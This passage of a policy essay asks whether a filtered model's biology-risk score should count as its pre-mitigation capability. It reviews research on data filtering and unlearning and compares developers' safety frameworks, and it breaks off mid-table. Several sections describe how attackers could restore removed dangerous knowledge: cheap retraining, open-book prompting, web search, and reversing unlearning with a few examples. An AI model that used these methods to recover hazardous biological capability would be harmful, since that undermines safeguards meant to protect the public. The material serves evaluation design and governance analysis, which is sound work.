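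Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance in training. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to translate a change in these scores into a change in biological risk. But the controls show that a filter's effect depends on the model's size, the amount of training, and the kind of virus.

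### Giving the knowledge back

The effect also depends on what the tester gives the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each in two ways. In the closed-book version, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract with the answer in it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book questions. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with open-book prompts.

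The closed-book score applies to an attacker who has only the model, and the open-book score applies to one who also has the right papers. A tester who ran only one set of questions might conclude that filtering had solved the problem, if the questions were closed-book, or that it had failed, if they were open-book.

Retraining experiments usually measure how much new text a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, so recovery is defined relative to the unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia and then retrained them on biology. A model treated with RMU caught up after 13 million tokens. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was, and the model trained with selective gradient masking needed 92 million.

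The size of this advantage varies between experiments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, while the model with token removal needed 13 times as many. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers removed medicine and general biology, subjects on which good training text is easy to find.

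O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of risky biology and describe them as resisting attacks of up to that size. Maiwald and colleagues instead treat that amount as the upper end of what it takes to recover the capability, and estimate that such a run would cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text.

Recovery was similarly cheap in their own protein models. They retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. The most expensive recovery, for the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end AI chip and cost less than $80. The estimate excludes the work of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Larger models cost more to restore because each token of retraining takes more computation, and they also needed more tokens because they had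 further to catch up.

Some of the retrained models did better than their controls. At 650 million parameters, a filtered model retrained on viral proteins beat the unfiltered one by 1.9 percentage points at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch. The unfiltered model had trained on the same viral proteins, but they made up less than 1% of its general training set, while the retrained model's most recent training was on viral proteins alone. An attacker score can therefore exceed the twin score even when both models have trained on the same data.

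Another experiment by Maiwald and colleagues shows how treating two models differently can distort a comparison. They took the largest model with the broadest filter and trained it further on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. Its score for ranking mutations in *viral* proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model before that model had any extra training. But the same training improved the unfiltered model too. With both models trained further, the gap was 0.091, down from about 0.12, so only about a fifth of it had closed. The rest of the apparent recovery came from better elicitation, which would have raised any model's score.

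Maiwald and colleagues point to a case where no such comparison is possible. Other researchers retrained Evo 2, a published genome model, on the viral genomes that its developers had left out, and some of its abilities improved. Without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody knows how much ability the model lost to filtering, or what share of it the retraining restored.

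## Does a filtered model's score count as its pre-mitigation capability?

If a filtered model's score counts as its pre-mitigation capability, filtering the pretraining data can keep the model below a capability threshold. If it doesn't, the developer has to account for the capabilities of the same model trained without the filter. There is a reasonable argument for each answer, reconstructed here from premises that researchers and industry bodies have mostly defended separately.

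### The argument for counting the score

The argument for yes has three premises:

- A capability threshold concerns what someone could make the actual model do.
- If a model never learned a piece of knowledge, attackers have nothing to unlock.
- Tests without refusals and with retraining reach whatever attackers can reach.

If all of these are true, the testers have measured the capability that the threshold is about, and it doesn't matter that the developer used a filter to keep it low.

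The premise about the actual model fits how developers describe thresholds. METR summarises them as points at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk, and a model that nobody has trained poses none. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to measure the "full extent" of its models' capabilities, during development and before deployment.

One objection is that thresholds also govern security during development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs security controls during development, and one at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to deploy it. A score for the finished model may come too late to meet these requirements, and the company may hold something more dangerous than the model it releases.

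But if the filter ran before pretraining, every checkpoint a thief could steal is a filtered model, so the developer can still score actual models, as long as it scores all the ones it holds. Theft does pose another risk, because filtering can leave the developer with a collection of the dangerous documents an attacker would need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept back the text they had filtered out. They suspect that attackers will find good training data harder to get than computing power, and point out that the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make. A thief who stole the weights and the removed documents together would avoid most of that cost. The developer should therefore delete the documents or guard them about as closely as it would guard a model retrained on them.

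Tse and colleagues defend the premise about unlocking in almost the same words: "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* distinguishes the capabilities a model exposes to users from its underlying capabilities. Refusals limit only the exposed capabilities, while filtering lowers the underlying ones.

This premise is about knowledge and doesn't extend to everything a developer might filter out. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that toxicity is a general tendency, which a model can show without precise facts, while dangerous science depends on facts from a small part of the training data. If the danger lies in how a model tends to behave, filtering may leave much of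 that behavior for attackers to bring out.

Even when a filtered model lacks certain knowledge, an attacker can supply it through a search engine or documents in the prompt, and the model may be able to infer some of it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis, although neither subject is dangerous alone.

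The score already includes this kind of reasoning if the testers set problems to solve as well as facts to recall, and give the model time to think. It includes the use of search results and documents only if the testers supply them. The premise should therefore be weakened to say that attackers have nothing to unlock but can bring the knowledge in from outside, and the tests must allow for that. OpenAI already includes tools in some of its thresholds. For example, its Critical level for cyberattacks describes what a "tool-augmented model" can do.

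O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that depends on search may offer limited extra help, since people can search without it. That is less true for a novice who can find the right papers but can't understand them, because the model may be able to explain them.

The premise about testing has a different problem because attackers may use more compute than testers. O'Brien and colleagues retrained each filtered model for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps take very little compute.

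Every capability test has this weakness, so it can't be a reason to reject only filtered models' scores. But it affects those scores more, because each extra batch of good data may teach a filtered model something new, while further spending gains an attacker little when refusals are the only safeguard. A filtered model's score therefore depends more on how much the testers spend.

Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers could extract than ordinary tests do. O'Brien and colleagues more accurately describe their own attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst case. Testers can get closer to the worst case by using better resources than the attackers they expect. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers already give their evaluation teams at least as much access as they expect adversaries to have. The developer of a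 filtered model can go further by retraining it on the documents that were removed. If the model is open-weight, the developer also has to allow for the better methods attackers will have years from now, because it can't take the weights back.

With these repairs, the argument supports counting the attacker score, which testers get by retraining the model and giving it search and documents, with resources at least equal to the relevant attacker's. It doesn't support stopping at the refusal-free score. In the earlier invented example, a developer that stopped at the refusal-free score of 38% would have skipped the web-search test, where the model scored 54%, above the 50% threshold.

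### The argument against counting it

The argument for no also has three premises:

- A measure that a developer takes to reduce risk is a mitigation, whatever stage the developer takes it at.
- A mitigation needs its own evidence that it works.
- If the developer counts a filter inside the capability score, the filter escapes that evidence.

On this argument, filtering is a mitigation, so the filtered model's score can't be a pre-mitigation score, and the developer has to use the twin score instead.

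Calling a filter a mitigation is well supported. The Frontier Model Forum lists filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation mitigations", and Tse and colleagues list data curation among the mitigations developers can apply before the weights exist. The Forum also expects developers to verify that their mitigations reduce risk. It describes testing safeguards individually, which helps locate weaknesses, and together, to show how the whole system behaves. OpenAI evaluates both models and safeguards at every stage, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

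The Forum's second assessment covers only models that cross a threshold in the first, so a developer whose filter keeps a model below that threshold never has to show that the filter works. The Forum doesn't draw this conclusion itself.

Measures meant to remove dangerous knowledge can fail in ways their designers don't expect. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by further training the filtered models on false information about dangerous biology, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess the answers. They also found, in 2025, that several frontier developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged the result.

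### Two developers with identical weights

A thought experiment casts doubt on the idea that a filter's purpose determines whether it is a mitigation. Two developers start with the same collection of text. Developer A removes 10,000 documents because they describe how to grow dangerous viruses. Developer B removes the same 10,000 because they are bad scans full of garbled characters, which it thinks would make its model write worse. Both developers then train with the same code, settings and random numbers, and get identical weights.

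A removed the documents to reduce risk, so it applied a mitigation, while B did not. Suppose both models score 38% without refusals, and a model trained on all the documents would have scored 62%. If the threshold is 50%, A's pre-mitigation capability is above it, at 62%, and B's is below it, at 38%. A then needs more safeguards because it filtered for safety, while B can publish its weights, even though anyone who downloaded B's model would have the same file as someone who stole A's.

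A defender of the argument could ignore motives and count any removal that makes a model less dangerous as a mitigation. B's filter would then be a mitigation too. But every training set leaves out most of what people have written, including books the developer couldn't license and websites it never visited, and many of these gaps could lower the model's score in some field. If motive no longer separates the filter from the other gaps, it is unclear which documents the unfiltered twin should have been trained on.

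Separating the score from the duty to provide evidence works better. If A tells the public or a regulator that its filter makes the model safe, A should have to show that the filter works. B has made no such claim, so it doesn't have to provide that evidence. This approach keeps the premise that mitigations need evidence but drops the idea that identical models can have different capabilities.

Developers often have mixed motives for filtering data. When Anthropic filtered its training data, it adjusted the cut-off to get different trade-offs between safety and usefulness. A rule that depended on motive would encourage developers to describe their filters as quality control.

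A developer's training data is easier to check than its reasons for choosing that data. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most capable ones, applies stricter measures to a model specially trained on biological data. This rule would treat A and B alike, because their models were trained on the same documents.

The reason the documents were missing makes no difference to the present models, but it may help forecast when each company will cross a threshold. Developer B might buy better scanning software and put the 10,000 documents back into the training data for its next model, while Developer A would presumably leave them out.

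### Whether a low score is evidence enough

Another objection to the premise that a mitigation needs its own evidence is that a low score may be enough. Testers may have removed a model's refusals, retrained it, given it search, and still failed to get it to do the dangerous task. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works arguing that, when a model withstands many kinds of tampering, this is strong evidence that it lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour. They see such results as support for an inability safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. The same experiments would then both measure the model's capability and test the filter.

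This objection is right for a decision about the present model. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release doesn't need to know whether its low score came from the filter, its small size or a short training run.

The cause of a low score does matter for decisions about later models. A developer may put the same filter on a model ten times larger and expect another low score. If the first model scored low only because it was small, that expectation has no basis, so a developer that plans to reuse a filter has reason to find out what the filter does. Bowen and colleagues similarly recommend testing refusals even on a model with no dangerous capabilities, because the developer will depend on its refusal methods when it has a more dangerous model.

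### Whether denying credit discourages filtering

The last objection is that developers would have less reason to filter. A filter takes work to build, and one that is too broad removes science that users need. If the filtered model still has to meet every requirement that would have applied without the filter, the developer gets no benefit from filtering under the framework, and might leave the data alone and rely on refusals.

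A developer who leaves the filter out of the capability score can still get credit for it in the second assessment, an estimate of the risk that remains after all mitigations. A filter that works should make it easier to show that this risk is acceptable. Filtering also has benefits that don't depend on a framework. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recommends it as the safer choice while developers lack robust safeguards to add after training.

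The reply is weaker when applied to security requirements. If crossing the threshold requires strong protection against theft, crediting the filtering in the second assessment may not remove that requirement. The developer would then pay to guard the filtered weights as if they contained the knowledge that was filtered out.

It is weaker still for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues explain that publishing the weights removes most of the controls developers use at deployment, such as identity checks and restrictions on what users can ask. A company selling access to a closed model can respond to a high twin score by adding those controls. An open-weight developer can't do that without restricting access, and filtering is one of its few lasting safeguards. If it gets no credit for filtering, it may be unable to release the model openly and still meet the framework's requirements.

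A framework could address both the incentive problem and the missing evidence by letting the developer use the attacker score while requiring evidence for any filter the developer relies on to stay below the threshold. The filter goes unexamined only if the framework doesn't require scrutiny until a model reaches the threshold.

### Counting the same filter twice

A developer will underestimate the risk if it counts a filter's effect twice, once in the capability score and again as a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of attackers would succeed with an unfiltered model and 2% with the filtered one. The developer's testers have only the filtered model, and they correctly report 2%. Another team then lists the filter as a safeguard, credits it with a fourfold reduction, and divides the 2% by four. The developer now expects 0.5% of attackers to succeed, when the true figure is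 still 2%.

In general, let r be the success rate with the unfiltered model, f the fraction of that success that remains after filtering, and s the fraction that remains after all later safeguards. The remaining risk is

r × f × s.

A test of the filtered model already gives r × f, so the developer should multiply only by s. Multiplying by f again gives r × f² × s, which is too low by a factor of 1/f. Here f is one quarter, so the estimate is a quarter of the correct value. The error grows as the filter gets more effective, and with a filter that cut success tenfold, the estimate would be a tenth of the correct value.

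The developer can avoid the error with either meaning of "pre-mitigation", as long as it counts the filter only once. Suppose refusals and monitoring stop half of the attackers who would otherwise succeed. The developer then gets 1% whether it starts from the unfiltered model (8% × ¼ × ½) or the filtered one (2% × ½).

The starting point still matters if a framework has a threshold. If the threshold were a 5% success rate, the developer that started from 8% would have to assess its safeguards. The developer that started from 2% might never calculate its remaining risk, even though that risk would be the same for both.

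The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model how much safeguards reduce risk compared with an "unmitigated baseline". A developer that uses this method needs to record whether its baseline includes the filter. Otherwise, someone could easily use the filtered model's score as the baseline and subtract the filter's effect a second time.

Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The 2% of attackers who succeed despite the filter may be those who bring their own scientific papers, and they may also be better than average at jailbreaks. If refusals stopped only a tenth of them, the remaining risk would be 1.8% instead of 1%. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering and circuit breaking made up for some of each other's weaknesses, but the two together failed when attackers both retrained the model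 and put documents in the prompt. Developers should therefore measure the effect of refusals on the filtered model, against attackers who can get past the filter, rather than use a figure from another model.

### A developer that keeps the twin for trusted users

Suppose the developer of a closed model offers a filtered version to the public and keeps the unfiltered twin for approved scientists.

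On the view that the score counts, these are two actual models, each with its own score. In the earlier example, the scientists' model is over the threshold at 62%, so it needs protection against theft and checks on who uses it. The public model needs its own tests, including tests with retraining and search. On the view that the score doesn't count, the public model's pre-mitigation capability is 62% too, so the developer also has to show that the filter and its other safeguards make that version acceptable.

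With the twin available, this extra duty adds little work, because the developer can run the same tests on both models and report the difference. Both arguments are also reasons to give the twin strong security. Bowen and colleagues warn that companies that keep pre-mitigation weights for research are particularly exposed to theft, and a company that keeps them for customers would be too.

The twin also creates a risk for the public model. Training data on dangerous biology is otherwise hard to find, but someone with trusted access could collect the twin's answers on the subject and use them to retrain a stolen or published copy of the filtered model. The filtered model's attacker score therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer controls access to the twin, and a test that ignored this would understate the risk.

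Whether the filtered version can have its own score also depends on how the developer separates it from the unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues note that a developer can get both versions by confining the dangerous knowledge to a few parameters. If the developer runs one set of weights and switches those parameters on only for approved users, the switch is an access control. It could fail, and anyone who stole the weights would have the dangerous knowledge too, so the developer should score the model with those parameters on. If the developer deletes the parameters from the public copy, that copy can have its own score.

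O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third arrangement for closed models, in which the developer trains only a filtered model and connects it to a database of dual-use knowledge when a trusted user needs that knowledge. The developer then has no unfiltered weights to lose, but it has to protect the database. It also needs to test the model with the database connected, because trusted users get that version.

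### A model unlearned after pretraining

A developer can keep a copy of a model from before unlearning, so "pre-mitigation" has its ordinary meaning here. Those who argue against counting the final model's score as its pre-mitigation capability can use the earlier copy's score instead.

The argument for counting the score is weaker because the model did learn the knowledge, and attackers may be able to unlock it. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to obscure dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have broken leading methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing specific patterns in their internal activity. An attacker with the weights could therefore recover much of what the developer tried to erase. A careful tester would discover this, and the attacker score would be close to the score from before unlearning.

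The two arguments therefore lead to nearly the same answer for present methods. The worst score to use is one measured right after unlearning, with no attempt to reverse it, because that score is low whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

A better unlearning method might separate the arguments again. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the dangerous subject, destroys every earlier copy, and finds that even long retraining restores the knowledge no faster than it would teach a model that had never seen the subject. The argument for counting should then apply to this model as it does to a filtered one, because attackers can't recover the knowledge from the weights. It should apply even though the premise that the model never learned the knowledge is false here. Filtering is a good reason to expect that the knowledge can't be recovered, but the evidence comes from the retraining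 tests. Under the argument against counting, the score from before unlearning would still be the pre-mitigation capability, even though nobody could run the model that produced it.

### A filtered model that later gets web search

Suppose a closed model has no tools and scores 38% without refusals. The developer has tested it with retraining and found it below the 50% threshold. A year later, the developer connects the model to a search engine, and its score without refusals rises to 54%, even though the weights haven't changed.

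Under the argument for counting the filtered model's score, the model has now crossed the threshold. The old score was right for attackers who could reach the model only through the developer's service, until the service added search. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its tools, training or form of release, which includes adding search.

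According to the argument against counting the filtered model's score, the model was over the threshold from the start because its unfiltered twin scored 62%. Search might raise the twin's score only a little, say to 64%, since the twin's training data already covered most of what it would look up. With search, the filter would then lower the score by 10 points instead of 24. The classification stays the same, but the developer's evidence that the filter works is out of date.

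Both arguments require new tests when the developer adds search, but they differ on which safeguards must already be in place. If the filtered score counted, the developer may have built no biology safeguards beyond the filter, and it will have to hold back search while it builds them. It should already have them if the twin score counted. The difference would matter most if the developer forgot to retest, because a developer relying on the low filtered score would then have released a model over the threshold with the filter as its only safeguard.

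Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine the same day, so its developer should include search in the tests before release. If the model in this example were open-weight, it would be over the threshold from the beginning on either argument, rather than a year later.

### Which disagreements change a duty

Whether to call filtering a mitigation is mostly a question of wording. Someone can call it one and still think that a threshold should apply to the actual model's abilities. The conflict arises because "pre-mitigation capability" seems to mean the capability of a model without any mitigations. If a framework instead required developers to measure the model's ability after testers had removed its refusals, retrained it and given it tools, they would know what to measure without settling what counts as a mitigation. The choice of starting point for calculating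 the remaining risk is also a question of wording, provided the developer counts the filter once and finishes the calculation. For unlearning that attackers can easily reverse, the choice of argument hardly changes the result.

The disagreement matters when the twin score is above the threshold and the attacker score is below it. Depending on which score counts, the developer may be required to have strong security, a full safeguard assessment and protections prepared in advance, or none of these.

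The argument for counting the filtered model's score is stronger when deciding how to secure the weights. If nobody has trained the unfiltered twin, there is no reason to guard the filtered weights for an ability they don't have. The developer still needs to secure the removed documents and any unfiltered model it has kept. But a developer that relies on a filter to stay below a threshold should have to say so and show that the filter's effect survives retraining and search, so the argument against counting the score is stronger when deciding what evidence to require.

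These positions are compatible, so a framework could use the attacker score for its threshold and require separate evidence for the filter. But a developer may be unable to run a convincing attack, perhaps because it lacks good training data or expert testers. A low attacker score is then weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do. An estimate of the twin score is more cautious, although a determined attacker could exceed that too. This caution matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if the low score turns out to be wrong.

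## How developers' frameworks classify data filtering

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, judges a model by what an attacker could get out of it, so the score already reflects any data filtering. But the framework also lists filtering among the safeguards for models that have crossed a threshold, and it doesn't say how to treat a filter that keeps a model below the threshold. The other large companies' threshold definitions don't mention filtering. The clearest treatment is in an example METR wrote for an imaginary developer.

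### Which model OpenAI tests

Version 2 no longer uses the term "pre-mitigation". OpenAI's testers try to estimate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract from the "deployment candidate model", the model OpenAI is considering for release. They test a variant that does not refuse requests, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they also fine-tune the model as an attacker could.

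All of these steps start from weights OpenAI has already trained, and none requires a model trained on the removed documents. OpenAI's rule therefore requires the attacker score, which is a stricter test than one that only removes refusals. A tester looking for the best scaffold would probably include web search, which raised the filtered model's score above the threshold in the earlier hypothetical example.

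OpenAI also reapplies the framework after it significantly changes how it deploys a model, if the change makes the earlier reports inapplicable. Its examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding major features. These are also the changes most likely to let users give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks.

### Where OpenAI lists filtering

The test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If a model has reached the High level, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report describing how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, and how much risk remains. In an appendix, OpenAI lists "unlearning or training-data filtering to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge" as one example of a safeguard against malicious users of such models.

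OpenAI puts this example of data filtering under "robustness", the claim that malicious users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model. It puts refusal training there too, and the checks it suggests suit refusals better than filters. They include counting jailbreaks found in use, offering rewards for new ones, and running jailbreak benchmarks. A jailbreak gets a model to use knowledge it already has, so a low count may only mean that the refusals are good.

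OpenAI also suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack the system, and measuring their success against the resources they used. This could test a filter if the testers were allowed to retrain the model and give it documents. The test would then measure how much data and computing power it takes to restore the ability. OpenAI presents all of these as examples, not as a checklist.

A separate table covers models that might cause harm on their own. One claim is "lack of autonomous capability", meaning that the model can't carry out the harmful task without a person. OpenAI's entry in the column for supporting safeguards is "Not applicable, as this involves capability evaluation." OpenAI thus treats a missing skill as a test result here, although it classifies removing knowledge as a safeguard in the table on malicious users.

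Part of the reason for the difference is that autonomy is usually separate from the ability that put the model over the threshold. A model can reach High in biology and still be poor at working alone. But if a developer made its model less autonomous by filtering the training data, the table would have no place to record the filter.

### Whether the text resolves the tension

The testing rule and the list of safeguards are compatible if a filtered model still reaches High. OpenAI treats biological and chemical weapons as one category, so a filter might remove a model's knowledge of chemical weapons while its biological capabilities still put it over the threshold. The Safeguards Report could then cite the filter as a safeguard that blocks the chemical routes.

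Unlearning is harder to classify. Suppose OpenAI finds that a finished model has High capability and then makes it unlearn the dangerous subject. The altered model is a new candidate for deployment, so it goes through the capability tests that every covered model takes before deployment. If it now scores below High, the framework doesn't specify whether the original finding still applies, with unlearning counted as a safeguard, or no longer applies.

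The largest gap, which the Frontier Model Forum's scheme also has, arises when a filter keeps a model below High from the start. The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend no further action, so nobody has to write a Safeguards Report.

In item 9 of its framework's change log, OpenAI says it is moving beyond "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model", which produced the post-mitigation ratings in the 2023 version. It now wants each safeguard assessed separately, with a chosen method and a minimum standard. OpenAI doesn't explain the flaw there, but the problem is probably that refusals lower a model's score without removing the knowledge being tested.

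Taken literally, the criticism applies to every test of a filtered model, because the safeguard is already in the weights. The concern that probably motivates it applies less when testers remove refusals, add tools and fine-tune the model, because they can then find out how easily the knowledge comes back. The concern would still apply to a tester who asked a filtered model closed-book questions and took a low score as proof that the filter worked.

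So the text specifies which model to measure but not what evidence the filter needs, though some provisions would let OpenAI ask for that evidence. The Safety Advisory Group considers all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods are, and can order further research. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and a filter chosen because of a forecast would count as such work.

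OpenAI promises to describe its safeguards only for models beyond High. But for all major deployments, it promises to publish any context about a model's development that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". That would seem to include a data filter that kept a model below High.

OpenAI has reasons to prefer safeguards other than data filtering. It states in the change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". When it announced version 2 of its framework, it said it expected some of AI's greatest benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including the dangerous fields that the framework tracks. A broad filter would weaken models in those fields.

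### Models made from other models

A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes from an earlier model by distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), fine-tuning, or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). If the earlier model was below the High capability threshold, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

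This is a reasonable shortcut for quantisation, which adds no knowledge. It is riskier when OpenAI fine-tunes a filtered model. For example, a version trained to summarise virology papers for hospitals might regain some of the knowledge the filter removed. The exception for a rise in capability would cover this case, but only if the staff responsible knew about the filter and noticed that the new training data overlapped with what it removed.

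The footnote doesn't cover a harmless model distilled from a dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might use distillation to make a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The developer would still have the original, which would be roughly equivalent to an unfiltered version of the new model. The Forum cautions that it is unclear how well this method keeps users from reconstructing the missing abilities.

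### OpenAI's newer documents

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. In it, OpenAI mentions neither data filtering nor unlearning and doesn't say which version of a model its testers use. In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI says only that it fits its measures to a model's capability and deployment, and it describes ways to find out whether more measures are needed, such as monitoring and expert advice.

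This omission doesn't exclude filtering. When OpenAI (2026) released the document, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The document's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons also repeats the older framework's definition of High almost word for word. The older testing rule therefore probably still applies, though this is an inference.

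The newer document adds a useful requirement that OpenAI record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons might no longer hold. If OpenAI relied on a filter, those conditions should include an attacker retraining the model or giving it the documents the filter removed.

OpenAI was still using version 2 of its framework on 1 September 2026, when it placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework and introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. Because of that change, the new version needs a clear rule for built-in safeguards more than version 2 did.

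OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, a model learns from rewards for good results. Developers could use a similar document for pretraining to justify a data filter before they had any score to compare with a threshold.

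### The industry body's classification

The Frontier Model Forum sorts mitigations into five classes: those that limit what a model can do, shape how it behaves, detect and block misuse, control who has access, and help outsiders defend themselves. Data filtering belongs to the first class, "capability limitation mitigations".

Unlearning and distillation, which belong to the same class as data filtering, fit the Forum's two-stage scheme because a developer can start from a finished model that has crossed a threshold. Filtering fits the scheme only if the developer pretrains the model again.

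The Forum also recommends combining filters with other mitigations, though its scheme doesn't require this if the filter keeps the model below the threshold. It reports that developers rely more on measures they add after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

### METR's example for an imaginary developer

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) puts data filtering in both categories. Although it is written as "we", it is a text for a hypothetical developer, which real developers are free to copy. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and notes that it doesn't necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

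METR's example has a risk tier for models that could give non-experts expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it does about as well on biological risk benchmarks as three models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose developers had already taken precautions. For each tier, METR lists what the developer must do and when. For this one, the developer must first filter hazardous chemical and biological data "to help prevent a model from reaching this risk tier". It must have strong security in place before building a model that reaches the tier, and identity checks, monitoring and refusals in place before releasing one.

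METR therefore expects a filter to lower the score that determines the tier. This would benefit the developer greatly, because the example forbids publishing the weights of a model that reaches the tier.

METR also lists filtering among the safety mitigations that its imaginary developer already uses. This creates no conflict, because the developer must test its mitigations whatever the model's tier. The more it relies on a mitigation, the more thoroughly it must test it, including under fine-tuning and jailbreak attacks. A filter that kept a model below the tier would therefore need strong evidence that it works. This closely matches the earlier proposal to use the attacker score for the threshold and require separate evidence for the filter.

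Under the rules for testers, the developer must tell them whether any training or modification "silently reduced" capabilities relevant to the risk, which would seem to include filtering. The developer also gives them refusal-free variants, or whichever versions have the fewest safety mitigations. METR counts filtering as a mitigation, so this wording would cover an equivalent model trained without the filter if the developer had one, but it doesn't require the developer to train one.

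The example also has a weakness. METR suggests identity checks for users whose prompts or fine-tuning data could substantially raise a model's chemical or biological abilities. These checks would suit a filtered model well, but the example calls for them only after a model has reached a higher tier, so a developer whose filter kept its model below that tier wouldn't be asked to use them.

### A condition on the training data

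METR has a template for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. These developers can use lighter measures as long as their models score below set levels on both general benchmarks and tests of dangerous skills, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, stricter measures apply.

The condition on data depends on what the model was trained on, regardless of its score. It counts extra biology data against a developer but gives no credit for removing biology data. Filtering could lower a model's scores on tests of dangerous skills but would hardly change its scores in mathematics or programming, so a model strong in those subjects would come under the stricter measures however little biology it knew. The developer would then have to test the model's dangerous abilities as an attacker with the full weights and code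 might, including by fine-tuning it and connecting it to tools.

The template also calls for a forecast of how much more training would take a developer's models over the thresholds. A forecast based on models trained on filtered data holds only if the developer keeps filtering. If the next model were trained on unfiltered data, it could cross the thresholds much sooner than forecast.

### The other companies

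The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison counts seven companies whose frameworks aim to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. A score that was low only because the model refused wouldn't satisfy that aim. But the aim concerns what the model itself can do, so it doesn't imply a second score for a version trained on different data.

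Google DeepMind's definition comes closest to the idea of a pre-mitigation score. Its thresholds are the levels at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". This phrase describes how dangerous a given level of ability would be without protection, which does not necessarily mean that testers should ignore the effect of a filter. Google DeepMind defines each level by the capabilities a model "must possess", and a filtered model may not possess them. The more natural reading is therefore that testers should use the filtered model's own score.

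Amazon's definition follows the usual order, in which the developer applies safeguards after tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Meta asks how far a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and stops development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Both definitions are about the model being assessed and don't mention a model trained on different data.

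Microsoft's lowest level for CBRN weapons covers a model that doesn't respond to questions about attacks with them, or responds only with public information. A model might therefore qualify because it refuses to give dangerous information or because it has none. Testers need a version of the model without refusals to distinguish the two cases.

xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, and METR doesn't count it among the companies that aim to bring out full capabilities. Unless xAI's testers remove refusals anyway, a low score could come from either refusals or missing knowledge. METR doesn't count NVIDIA as having capability thresholds at all. NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, so a filter could affect the category only through the first of these.

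In the table, "silent" means the document doesn't mention filtering. "Silent in the definition" means only that the company's threshold definitions don't mention it, which is a weaker finding because companies usually list their mitigations elsewhere.

| Document | What the developer assesses | Data filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | The release candidate with almost no refusals, and with fine-tuning if OpenAI will publish the weights | Named as a safeguard for models over the threshold |
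| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The model's risk tier; version tested not stated | Silent |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Whether the model needs stronger protections | Silent in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Capabilities that would be dangerous without mitigations | Silent in the definition |
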